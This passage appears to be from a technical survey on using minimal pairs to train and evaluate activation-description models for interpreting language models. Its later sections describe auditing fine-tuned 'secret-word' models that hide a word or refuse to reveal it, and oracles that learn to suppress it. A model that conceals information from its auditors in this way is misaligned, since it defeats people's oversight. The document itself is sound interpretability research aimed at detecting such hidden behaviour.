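Take "The soup was superb" and "The soup was awful", then put "hardly" before both adjectives. The same swap of words now changes the verdict in the opposite direction. To allow for this, the sum needs another term:

$$h_{i,v} = k_i + a_v + g_{i,v} + \varepsilon_{i,v}$$

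Here $g_{i,v}$ is the interaction, the part of the attribute's effect that depends on the context. Subtraction removes $k_i$ but leaves the difference between the two interaction terms. If half the pairs in a dataset contain "hardly", the average difference may contain almost no information about the verdict, even though the verdict changes in every pair.

How often this happens in real models varies widely with the attribute. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared single differences with their average on the same 36 datasets. The differences mostly agreed in direction for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but they scattered for the hardest, and some were perpendicular to the average. Adding the average to the model's activations pushed the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all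 test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Scatter alone does not prove an interaction, since large noise would also produce it. Repeating the edit in each context with several synonyms could distinguish the two. If the differences agree within a context but not between contexts, the scatter is due to context.

*Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a prefix about Bob, who rode a desert animal in Egypt. "Desert" and "animal" each fit both a camel and a lizard, but the whole description fits only the camel. In a Llama model, the prefix's direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for "desert", with a cosine of −0.04. If the model had simply added up the concepts in the prefix, the two directions should have overlapped more. Still, the "desert" direction also separated camel from lizard on the study's 80 objects, so the two directions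 shared some useful information.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) suggests that the problem grows with depth. The study splits the representation of a word into a part for the individual word, a part for its class, and an interaction between them. In six models, the interaction at the word's own position grew in the higher layers. The preceding text, a possible cause of this growth, predicted only a small part of the interaction at the deepest layer.

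Even one attribute can have several directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares four directions for whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, each obtained with a different cue in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, three of them aligned with one another, with cosines between 0.49 and 0.82, and the fourth aligned with none. Smaller models showed no consistent alignment. The directions came from different layers, which may account for some of the disagreement. A dataset built with a single template would not reveal these differences, because all its pairs would show the same direction.

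### Where the difference appears

In the Lyon and Oslo sentences, the activation difference is exactly zero at every word before the city. If both sentences continue "and she likes it there", the difference spreads to the later words in steps.

Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position, so the two inputs differ only at the city. In the first layer, attention can bring information from the city's position to the later tokens "and", "she", "likes", "it" and "there", and their activations start to differ too. Each further layer can move more information forward and process what has already arrived. By the middle layers, the activation at "there" may contain a lot of information about the city, since the word refers to it.

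A researcher trying to hinder text inversion will prefer these later positions, where the tokens match. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that share a question but differ in an earlier persona phrase, such as one that tells the model it is honest. It takes the difference in activations at the last token, before the model replies. The paper warns that some relevant information may stay at earlier positions, where attention can still retrieve it when needed. A description model that receives only the last activation could therefore miss an attribute that the target model can still use.

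Choosing a layer involves a similar compromise. Higher layers contain more of what the model has inferred about the city, but *Everyone Was Right* suggests that the inference there depends more on the particular word and its surroundings.

### The changed words

The difference between the two activations at the edited position inevitably includes the identity of the changed words. "Lyon" and "Oslo" differ in spelling and frequency as well as in country, and the target model represents at least some of this. A description model can therefore still answer by text inversion at this position.

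Averaging removes the effect of individual words only if the words vary. Suppose a researcher wants the difference between France and Norway, and pairs Lyon with Oslo, Nice with Bergen, and Lille with Trondheim. Lyon's peculiarities appear in only one pair, so they contribute less to the average as more city pairs are added, while the difference between the countries remains. Adding sentences without adding city pairs doesn't have this effect, so the average over a thousand sentences built on the same ten pairs still contains the peculiarities of those cities.

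Averaging does not remove the identity of the contrasting words if every pair uses the same two. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds 100 text pairs for each concept from a template, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The subject changes from pair to pair, so the effect of any particular subject averages out. But the last word is always "happy" or "sad", so the average contains the difference between those two words along with any difference between the moods. Using "cheerful", "glad" and "delighted" in some of the pairs would weaken the contribution of any one word.

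The format of the pairs can likewise affect the difference between their activations, as Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* They used NormBank, a dataset in which a behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the setting. When they computed the average difference vector, the answer options were always A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then added this vector to the activations of four models and reassigned the letters.

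The vector mostly favoured the old letter. If it represented the judgement, it would have favoured whichever letter now stood for the intended answer. With A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the log-likelihood margin moved by 3.00 towards the old letter and by 0.33 away from the intended meaning. The vector also favoured the old letter under the other four reassignments. A part of the vector with 15.4% of its squared length produced 96.3% of this effect. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the vector followed the meaning more than the letter. The researchers could not have told the two cases apart without reassigning the letters.

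### Swapping activations between members

Two activations may differ in ways that don't affect the target model's behavior. Researchers test for this with activation patching, in which they run the model on one input, replace an activation with the corresponding one from another input, and see whether the output changes. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) applied this method to phrases that repeat a word and found that the model stores different information at the two occurrences of "France", depending on what surrounds them.

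Minimal pairs suit this test because the swap transfers little besides the edited attribute. The pairs can also be audio. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) swaps activations between recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. In one collection of recordings, 866 of 1,014 held-out clips had a suitable partner. The study also compares its results with swaps of random three-dimensional parts of the activation, a sensible precaution because replacing almost any part can disturb a model.

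If a model gives Norway as the country after its activation for Lyon is swapped for one for Oslo, the new activation contains the country but may also contain everything else about Oslo. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this problem, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. In one example, Llama-2-7B processes "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace part of the activation at "Paris" with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part represents the continent, the model should answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the part represents only the continent, the model should still answer "French".

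The benchmark scores both requirements. Cause is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute takes the new value, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes keep their old ones. The final score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Swapping the whole activation ought to change every attribute at once. At best that gives a Cause of 100, an Iso of about 0 and a final score of about 50. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results, averaged over the five kinds of entity.

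| Part of the activation swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, trained without attribute labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace trained to change the chosen attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace also trained to leave the others alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

For cities outside the training data, the last step raised isolation (Iso) from 51 to 90 but lowered Cause from 73 to 57. None of the five supervised methods separated country from language or latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. If changing the sister's country always changes her language inside the model, then a description that mentions both may be accurate, but a test that accepts only one will give it a lower score.

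Separation of the country attribute improved with depth, with Iso rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, the middle of the model. This is slightly at odds with the growth of interactions in *Everyone Was Right*, but the two studies measure different things. A model may represent the country separately from the language and still represent each in a way that depends on the city.

Later work has not changed the picture much. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) included RAVEL in a larger benchmark and again found that subspaces trained on swaps did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into regions and reports scores of 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country when it uses only the regions' centres. Half the test pairs in the newer scoring protocol test the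 attribute that the method tries to change, and the other half test something that should stay the same (*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026). A method that did nothing would get roughly half of them right, so 59 for country is a modest result.

### Putting a difference into words

A description model can also receive the difference between the two activations. Most description models are trained only on ordinary activations, and a difference is unlike these because it lacks whatever they all have in common. Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to activation oracles to compare fine-tuned models with their originals, and those oracles had also been trained only on ordinary activations.

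Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied this question most thoroughly, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They first asked whether adding and subtracting activations changes the verbalizer's descriptions sensibly.

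#### Word analogies

The test uses an old observation about word vectors, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Blasi Núñez and colleagues put each of 905 words into a prompt and recorded the activations at the word and at a few tokens after it. They then built 30,176 combinations of the form

$$h(\text{king}) + h(\text{woman}) - h(\text{man})$$

and had the verbalizer describe each one four times. A description counted as a success if it contained the fourth word of the analogy, here "queen".

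At the position of the word itself, called the probe word, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the target. The subtracted word almost never appeared, while one of the added words appeared in 27 to 34% of descriptions and the other in 45 to 78%. So the verbalizer responds to the minus sign. Although "man" and "king" are closely related, subtracting "man" removes it from the description, while adding "king" often puts it in.

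Two controls test less interesting explanations for why "queen" appears. The verbalizer might write "woman" first, and that word might then lead it to "queen". If so, the target should be rarer in descriptions that contain neither added word, but it was more common in them, at 91 to 95%. Alternatively, one added word might suggest the target by itself, as Baghdad suggests Iraq. The researchers therefore described that word's activation alone and kept only the analogies in which the target never appeared. For these analogies, 77 to 82% of the combined vector's descriptions still contained the target.

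The result was weaker at later positions. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, Qwen's verbalizer named the target in 54% of descriptions and Llama's in 93%. Gemma-3-12B's named it in 73.5%, but this dropped to 39.8% under the second control because much of its success came from an added word. At the token for the assistant's role, just after the marker, all the verbalizers almost stopped naming the target. One token later, at a line break, Llama's was back to 87%, while the others reached at most 23%.

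These are strong results, but the analogy test is easier than describing a difference. Adding two activations and subtracting one leaves the equivalent of one whole activation, including whatever all activations share, so the result is close to what the verbalizer was trained on. Subtracting one activation from another removes that shared part. The test also uses isolated words, so it provides little evidence about contexts such as "hardly superb".

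#### Differences between two models

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used plain differences between the activations of fine-tuned models and those of their originals. They used secret-word models of the kind described earlier, 20 for each of the four originals. Before subtracting, they checked whether an autoencoder trained for the original could still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. For Qwen and the two Gemma models, it mostly could. For Llama, the share of variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret word, though it had started from a higher level. Reconstruction failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens.

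They then ran the same 20 neutral prompts through each secret-word model and its original, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the secret-word models, the verbalizer produced the secret word from at least one position, which it could not have done by text inversion.

The best positions came before the user's message, among the tokens that mark up the conversation and the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. Activations at these positions can differ between two versions of a model, because fine-tuning changes the weights that process every token, but they would be identical for two versions of a text given to the same model. An auditor can therefore look for a hidden word without designing a prompt to bring it out. However, the activations at these positions are the same for every prompt, so success on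 all 20 prompts is success on only one vector. Positions inside the user's message gave lower success rates, mostly below 30%, but the successes were spread more evenly across the models.

A comparison across models showed why such results need a control. For the Qwen models, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models with a different secret word, and "song" was also too common. Most other secret words appeared far more often in the verbalizer's descriptions for the right model than in those for the wrong ones.

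Three more Qwen models were fine-tuned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An automated auditor again had to identify the fine-tuning, this time from the verbalizer's descriptions, and was graded from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with the autoencoder, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that combines several simpler techniques. An auditor that could only talk to the models averaged 1.80. Most of the autoencoder's descriptions began with the format of a text, such as a blog article with a list, and mentioned finance only in passing if at all. The auditor treated the format as the main finding.

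#### Training on differences

Differences are unlike the activations that the verbalizer saw in training, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained it further on them, using reinforcement learning. Six secret-word models served for training, seven for choosing settings and seven for the final test. Analogies made up 70% of the training examples, to keep the verbalizer from losing its earlier ability. For a vector $z$ and a description $v$, the reward was

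$$r = -2\,\bigl(1-\cos(z,\mathrm{AR}(v))\bigr) + \alpha\, m(v)$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for a description from which the reconstructor AR can recover the vector. In the second term, $m(v)$ is 1 if the description names the target word and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=1$, the setting that worked best, naming the word added as much reward as raising the cosine by 0.5.

On the seven test models built from Qwen, descriptions named the right secret word 35.8% of the time on average, up from 9.2%. A given word mostly appeared in less than 2% of the descriptions for models with a different secret, so the verbalizer had not simply learned to list likely secrets. It did start to mention "snow" wrongly, in up to 12.6% of the descriptions for one of these models. Descriptions named five of the seven words much more often than before, but still rarely named "flag" or "flame". The verbalizer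 also improved at prompt positions that training had not used, and by about 6 percentage points on new analogies.

Gemma-3-12B improved much less, from 5.9% to 10.0%. The training data may explain this. Its secret-word examples all came from one token in the standard instruction. A given model's activation at that token is the same for every prompt, so the 840 examples contained only six different vectors.

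When the researchers halved the bonus for Qwen, nearly every description began to mention hints and secrets, whatever the input, but the descriptions named the actual word no more often in the long run. A description such as "the model is hiding a word" is true of all 20 models, so it doesn't distinguish them.

The test used new models but the same game, and the answer was always a single common word. It is still unknown whether this training would help with a hidden motive or a change in political opinion. Training also rewarded each description separately, so the verbalizer was never rewarded for distinguishing the two members of a pair.

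## Training a description model on pairs

The simplest way to reward a description model for telling the two members of a pair apart is to include both in the training data, with the same question and different answers. Researchers can also give the model both sets of activations at once, or change the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### Two ordinary examples

For the question "Does the sister live in France?", the right answer is "Yes" for the Lyon activations and "No" for the Oslo activations. The usual loss for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the description model assigns to the right answer. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

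Suppose the model ignores the activations, or uses only what the two members share. It then gives "Yes" the same probability $p$ both times, and its mean loss over the pair is

$$\frac{-\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2}=-\tfrac12\ln\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]\;\ge\;\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

because $p(1-p)$ is never more than one quarter. The same holds for the open question "Which country?", since the probabilities of "France" and "Norway" cannot add up to more than 1. If every pair has a mean loss of at least 0.69, so does the whole dataset. A lower figure therefore proves that the model distinguishes the two members of at least some pairs.

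Unpaired data has no such floor. Suppose 90% of the sisters named Amélie in a collection of unrelated sentences live in France, and 90% of those named Ingrid live elsewhere. A model that detects only the name and answers with 90% confidence has a mean loss of 0.33.

A small logistic model shows what training does with the name. Let $c$ be $+1$ for Amélie and $-1$ for Ingrid, and let $a$ be $+1$ for a French city and $-1$ for any other. The model computes a score $s=w_c c+w_a a$ and answers "Yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The two members of a pair have the same $c$ and opposite $a$, so with $u=w_c c$ their losses add up to

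$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{-w_a-u}\bigr)+\ln\bigl(1+e^{-w_a+u}\bigr)$$

Changing the sign of $u$ swaps the two terms and leaves their sum unchanged. Each term is strictly convex in $u$ (its graph curves upwards everywhere). A strictly convex function symmetric about zero has its minimum at zero, so the best weight on the name is $w_c=0$, whatever the weight on the city.

When a model trains on unpaired data, the name can outweigh the city. Suppose the name matches the answer 90% of the time, the model detects the kind of city correctly 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The best weights are then $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ for the name and $\ln 4\approx 1.4$ for the city, so for an Amélie in Oslo, the model favours France by odds of 9 to 4. Training on pairs instead reduces the name's weight to zero and leaves the city's weight unchanged.

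This benefit comes from balance, and pairing is one way to get it. A builder could also collect unrelated sentences in which each name appears equally often with each answer, but that balances only the features the builder has thought of. A pair balances everything in the shared context, including cues nobody has noticed.

Training penalizes reliance on the context less as the model gets better at detecting the attribute. In the logistic example, the loss curves about 30 times less sharply around $w_c=0$ when $w_a$ is 5 than when it is 1. A description model starts out as a language model, which may already associate Amélie with France. If it quickly learns to detect cities, that association adds almost nothing to the training loss, so it may survive and affect the model's descriptions when a city is hard to detect.

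Training on pairs also penalises the model for relying on context alone, but not for combining context with the word that changes. To get the verdict right for both "hardly superb" and "hardly awful", the model has to combine "hardly" with the adjective, and doing so lowers the loss.

None of this stops text inversion, because a description model that recovers the two city names also gives the two members different probabilities and can have a loss close to zero. In the logistic example, $a$ could equally be the city's name or something the target model inferred from it. Only the choice of pair can hinder inversion, and the floor of $\ln 2$ also applies to pairs built to do that.

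### Both activations at once

A researcher can give the description model both members of a pair together and ask what changed, instead of asking the same question about each one separately. An activation oracle's prompt would then contain two rows of placeholders, and the right answer might be "The sister lives in Lyon in the first and in Oslo in the second." Each pair should appear in both orders, because otherwise the model may learn that French cities come first.

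The choice of partners matters more in training on pairs than in training on separate examples. If Lyon's partner is always Oslo, the model can find "Lyon" in the first row and fill in "Oslo" from memory. With ten possible partners for each city, that guess is right only one time in ten.

Another option is to supply only the activation difference. This halves the number of placeholders and removes much of the shared context, so the description model has less to guess from. However, some of that context may be needed for a correct description. If "hardly" reverses the effect of the adjective, two nearly identical differences can represent opposite changes of opinion, and the description model cannot distinguish them.

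The usual injection formula for activation oracles is also a problem because it rescales every vector, discarding its length. The length of a difference indicates how much changed. After rescaling, the small difference from an irrelevant edit has the same length as the difference from a change of country. At the tokens before the edit, the difference is exactly zero, so the formula divides by zero. A builder could leave those tokens out and multiply all other differences by one fixed number, which would preserve their relative lengths.

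Giving the model both activations avoids these problems, but it lets the model reconstruct two texts and compare them. There is little evidence on which format works better. The closest comes from Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on activation differences between two models rather than between two texts.

### Requiring a gap between the members

A margin loss penalises the model unless its outputs for the two members of a pair differ by at least a set amount. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* after ordinary training on counterfactual examples had failed. Their probe outputs a single number, so their results apply only by analogy to a description model, which produces text.

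$\pi_{0.5}$ is a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A probe estimated from its activations what fraction of the task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On ordinary demonstrations, the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept the images and changed one word of the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". A robot moving the pear has made no progress with the apple, so the estimate should have gone back up to 1, but it hardly changed. The probe had probably relied on the images alone.

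Adding activations from the changed instructions to the training data, all with the label 1, did not fix the problem. This treated both members of each pair as ordinary examples. The probe could fit the new labels by shifting its overall level, without learning to distinguish the instructions, and its outputs for the two barely differed. One likely reason is that the labels were not opposites. Early in a task both labels are close to 1, so a probe that ignores the instruction incurs much less loss than one that ignores the difference between "Yes" and "No".

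Bhardwaj and colleagues then matched each activation $z_t$ with the activation $z'_t$ from the same moment under the changed instruction, and trained the probe $\varphi$ with the penalty

$$\bigl[m(t)+\varphi(z_t)-\varphi(z'_t)\bigr]_+^2$$

where the subscript means that negative values count as zero. This kind of penalty is called a hinge. It vanishes once the output for the changed instruction exceeds the other by the margin $m(t)$, which grew from 0.5 at the start of the task to 2.5 at the end. Adding a constant to both outputs leaves the penalty as it was, so shifting the level no longer helps.

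Because the hinge loss constrains only the gap between the outputs, the outputs can drift to extreme values and stop tracking progress. The researchers therefore added an ordinary loss on the absolute labels. With both terms, the probe tracked progress under the original instruction and stayed near 1 under the changed one.

The new probe was much less accurate on ordinary demonstrations, with an $R^2$ of 0.33, but the hinge may not be the cause. Bhardwaj and colleagues had also moved from layer 0 to layer 10, because a probe trained this way detected neither progress nor the instruction in the first five layers. The label of 1 was approximate too.

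In another of their tests, they changed the name of the fruit in the instruction and let the robot act. In all ten episodes it still reached for the original fruit. If the policy doesn't use the word "apple", it may have no internal estimate of progress with the apple, and the probe may only have learned to detect that the instruction doesn't match the scene. A probe can satisfy a loss that requires a gap between the members of a pair by using any feature that differs between them, whether or not the target model uses that feature.

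For a description model, the natural score is the log-probability of "France" minus that of "Norway". A hinge loss with a margin of 2 would require this score to be at least 2 higher for Lyon than for Oslo. Scores of 5 for Lyon and 3 for Oslo meet this requirement, but the model answers "France" both times because both scores are positive. Training therefore also needs the anchor, which here is the ordinary loss on each answer.

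A hinge is also the wrong fix for some faults. In the sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues, the oracle's tendency to answer "No" hid a difference in its scores. Much of the gap was already there, but the scores were at the wrong level, which an anchor corrects.

### The other member's answer as the rejected one

Preference training gives a model a better and a worse answer to the same input. A minimal pair supplies both without extra work. For the Lyon activations, "France" is the preferred answer and "Norway" is the rejected one, and for the Oslo activations the preference is reversed.

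In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, the loss for activations $h$, preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid h)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$. If neither model uses the activations, the bracket for Oslo is always the negative of the bracket for Lyon. Since $\sigma(-x)=1-\sigma(x)$, the mean loss over the pair is then at least $\ln 2$ by the same argument as before, so a model that still doesn't use the activations can't get below its starting loss.

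DPO has an advantage over ordinary training when answers are long. Suppose the two answers are "The writer's sister works as a nurse in France" and the same sentence with "Norway". The first eight words are the same in both, so their probabilities cancel in the DPO loss and the model is trained only on the country. Ordinary training would also make those eight words more probable.

But the loss can fall without the model getting better. Suppose that, given the Lyon activations, the model already assigns "Norway" a probability of one in a million. With $\beta=0.1$, reducing that to one in a billion cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.41, even if "France" becomes no more likely. Training is therefore most useful on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

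There is good evidence that preference training can improve a description model, but it comes from a different kind of preference pair. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two descriptions of one activation from one text. Its method, AVPO, trains a model to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at the text's last token. A separate language model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. Because the method is designed for text inversion, the results show how well a model can recover a text, but not whether it can detect anything beyond the text.

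For each text, the researchers sampled eight reconstructions and scored each on how well it preserved the general meaning, one specific detail, and the names and numbers. They used the scores to pick one preferred and one rejected reconstruction. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen model scored 0.389 after ordinary training, 0.472 after one round of DPO, and 0.624 after four rounds. The best earlier method scored 0.492.

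A control experiment tested whether good examples alone would have done as much. It used a Qwen model's descriptions of its own activations.

| Training | General meaning | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| Plus further training on the preferred descriptions only | 0.257 | 0.344 |
| Plus one round of DPO with preferred and rejected descriptions | 0.334 | 0.403 |

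Almost all of the gain required the rejected descriptions. This is the most encouraging result for using minimal pairs in preference training, because the description of each member of a pair can serve as the rejected description for the other.

The size of the gain is less certain than it looks, because the same language model supplied the rewards in training and judged the final answers. But the score for recovering the request's intent also rose, from 0.64 to 0.77, on a new set of harmful requests with a different judge.

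The training also had side effects. For the small Qwen model, the share of reconstructions that consisted largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. On clinical summaries, a Llama model's accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same accuracy the question-answering model achieves with no text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rewards rarely emphasised such attributes. A minimal pair rewards only one attribute, so training on pairs risks the same neglect unless the edited attribute varies a lot across the dataset.

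A rejected description sampled from the model contains mistakes the model makes, but it may differ from the preferred one in topic, details and length all at once. The other member's answer differs in a single fact, but it may be a mistake the model would never make. A builder could combine the two sources by sampling answers to both members and training on the cases where the model gives one member's answer to the other, such as Lyon's answer to Oslo.

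### Edits that should change nothing

A description model trained only on pairs with different answers is unlikely to learn to report that nothing changed. This is most obvious when the question is "What changed?", but even when the two members of a pair are separate examples, the model may treat irrelevant edits as meaningful. No-change pairs, such as the nurse in Lyon and the dentist in Lyon for a question about location, teach it to give the same answer to both.

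Pairs that should get the same description can be used in training as two examples with the same answer, or through a penalty on any difference between the model's two outputs. A model can also avoid this penalty by ignoring the activations and always giving the same answer, so the penalty has to be balanced against a loss that rewards changes in the answer.

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had to find this balance in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*. Their system converts an image of a face into a short list of numbers, one for each facial muscle movement, and estimates pain or emotion from the list. They edited this list by setting one number to zero. If that muscle movement should affect the estimate, a hinge loss penalized the system unless the estimate moved in the right direction by at least a set margin. If it should not,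 the penalty was the square of the change in the estimate.

Pain was a convenient test because a standard formula defines a pain score from six movements. At first the system had become too reactive, and its output stayed the same for only 32% of the irrelevant edits. Quadrupling the weight on the no-change penalty raised this to 91%. The overlap between the movements the system relied on and the six in the formula fell from 0.66 to 0.61, which could be chance. In the main comparison, the overlap was 0.57 with both penalties and 0.08 without them. Pain detection became slightly worse, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.83 to 0.79.

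Another of their controls shows how much the results depend on who decides which edits are irrelevant. For emotions, Huynh and colleagues scrambled the table of which movements matter for which emotion and trained the system again. Its agreement was 0.71 with the scrambled table and 0.44 with the correct one. A no-change pair can mislead in the same way. Suppose a builder decides that the sister's job is irrelevant to her income and trains a description model to give the same income for the nurse and the dentist. If the target model's estimate of her income differs between the two, the description model has been trained to leave out the difference.

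They also attached a small language model to put the explanation into words, and trained it to name the movements present in the face. When they removed an important movement from the list, the text stopped mentioning it only 6% of the time. Despite being trained on correct descriptions, the language model had been guessing from associated context, naming movements that usually occur together or go with the emotion.

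To address this, Huynh and colleagues made the name of a movement less probable whenever its number fell below one half. The text then dropped the removed movement 62% of the time. But this constraint was built into the system, and the language model was not trained on pairs. The constraint was possible because every movement had its own number and token. The 4,096 numbers in an activation have no such labels, so a description model has to learn to respond to a change. Whether training on pairs would have taught the language model to do so is an open question.

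### When an attribute never varies

*LatentQA* and its successors train on many personas, topics and opinions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies the opposite case, where the target model has one property throughout the oracle's training. The study fine-tunes copies of Qwen3-8B on the secret-word game described earlier, with "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book" as the hidden word. Cooperative copies give hints as before, and strict copies refuse direct requests for the word. The study then trains a separate oracle on each copy's activations, and a base oracle on the original Qwen3-8B's activations. All the oracles use the same recipe and training data, and differ only in which model supplies the activations.

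For cooperative models trained only on the game, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model was the worst at finding "leaf", though one would expect it to be the best. When the target model was giving hints, the base oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, oracles trained on models with a different word 71%, and the oracle trained on a model with the same word 35%. Counting near misses such as "tree" for "leaf" raises these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%.

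The study rules out text inversion with a same-text condition. The user asks for a hint, but the researchers fix the reply in advance, for example as "Okay, got it." The oracle receives the activations from this reply only. For the cooperative models, the table gives the share of answers that named the hidden word, averaged over the five words.

| Target model's fine-tuning data | Activations from | Base oracle | Oracles for other words | Oracle for the same word |
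|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | Hints | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Game only | Fixed replies | 68% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Half game, half ordinary chat | Hints | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Half game, half ordinary chat | Fixed replies | 84% | 33% | 15% |

On hints, the loss is clearly worst for an oracle's own word. With fixed replies and game-only models, the loss is nearly total whichever word the oracle trained on. This is more worrying because the fixed replies are the purest test of whether an oracle can detect something beyond the text. The strict models produced much smaller differences. On hints from the strict models trained only on the game, the three figures were 44%, 39% and 37%.

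According to the study, the oracle still contains the word but suppresses it before the output. A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle identified the target model's hidden word, out of five, about 93% of the time, almost as often as in the base oracle. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each fine-tuned model may leave a recognisable mark on its activations, and a probe could identify the model by that mark without detecting the word. The study raises this problem for its probes on the target models, but it also applies to its probes on the oracles.

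An intervention gives better evidence that the hidden word was present in the oracle. The researchers removed the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23 and left the other layers alone. This raised the probability of the hidden word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag", it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73. Undoing the training in a few layers could hardly have restored the word if it had been missing from the oracle.

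This shows where the suppression occurs but not why the oracle learned it. Lack of variation in the training data is a plausible cause. In the logistic example, suppose that $a$ is $+1$ in every training example and that the score also includes a constant $b$. Training then determines only the sum $w_a+b$, and the data do not favour a model that uses $a$ over one that ignores it.

That would explain why the oracle for "leaf" ignores the word, but not why it is worse at finding "leaf" than oracles trained without it. If every activation in training contains a trace of "leaf", and "leaf" is almost never the right answer, then any tendency to turn the trace into the word raises the loss. The simplest correction is to cancel the word near the output. The oracles started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on the game, so they did not inherit the rule against saying "leaf".

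Some of the study's results fit this explanation. In one experiment, a single target model hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle for "leaf" gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011, while the base oracle gave it 0.060 and the oracle for "moon" gave it 0.069. The pattern reversed for "moon". So the blind spot comes from the oracle and its training word, as it should if the explanation is right.

The models trained on half ordinary chat also partly fit this explanation. To measure how strong a trace the hidden word leaves on unrelated prompts, the researchers averaged the activation difference between a fine-tuned model and the original, then ranked all 151,936 vocabulary tokens by how well they matched that average. For game-only models, "leaf", "moon", "wave" and "flag" ranked between 352nd and 3,770th. For models trained on half ordinary chat, no hidden word ranked higher than 8,114th, and the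 oracles' blind spots were much smaller, as they should be if a weaker trace during training leads to less suppression.

The word "book" doesn't fit this explanation. Its trace on unrelated prompts was very weak even in the game-only model, where it ranked about 47,000th, but its oracle's blind spot was as large as the others. The base oracle also never named any game-only model's hidden word on unrelated prompts, even when asked for it, so such traces probably did not lead to many wrong answers during training. The explanation does not account for the near-total failure on other words when the replies are fixed, either.

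A direct test would vary the hidden word within one oracle's training, which the study did not do. A researcher could train a single oracle on activations from all five models in equal shares, with the same data and no question about the hidden word. If the word's constant presence causes the blind spots, most of them should disappear. A second oracle could also train on the question "What is the hidden word?", with the same prompt run through the "leaf" and "moon" models as a minimal pair. Comparing the two oracles would show how much the labelled contrast adds to the effect of varying the word alone.

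### What pairing itself adds

There are arguments for each of these training methods, but none of the experiments measures what pairing itself adds. Measuring that would require training one description model on pairs and another on the same number of unpaired examples, with everything else equal. Bauer and colleagues ran similarly controlled tests of changes to the oracle recipe, using 50 million training tokens each. Replacing the LatentQA questions raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, more than any other single change. Switching only the text for token prediction to the target model's own output brought it to 0.274. They did not test pairing, but their results suggest that changing the questions and answers is a promising way to improve description models.

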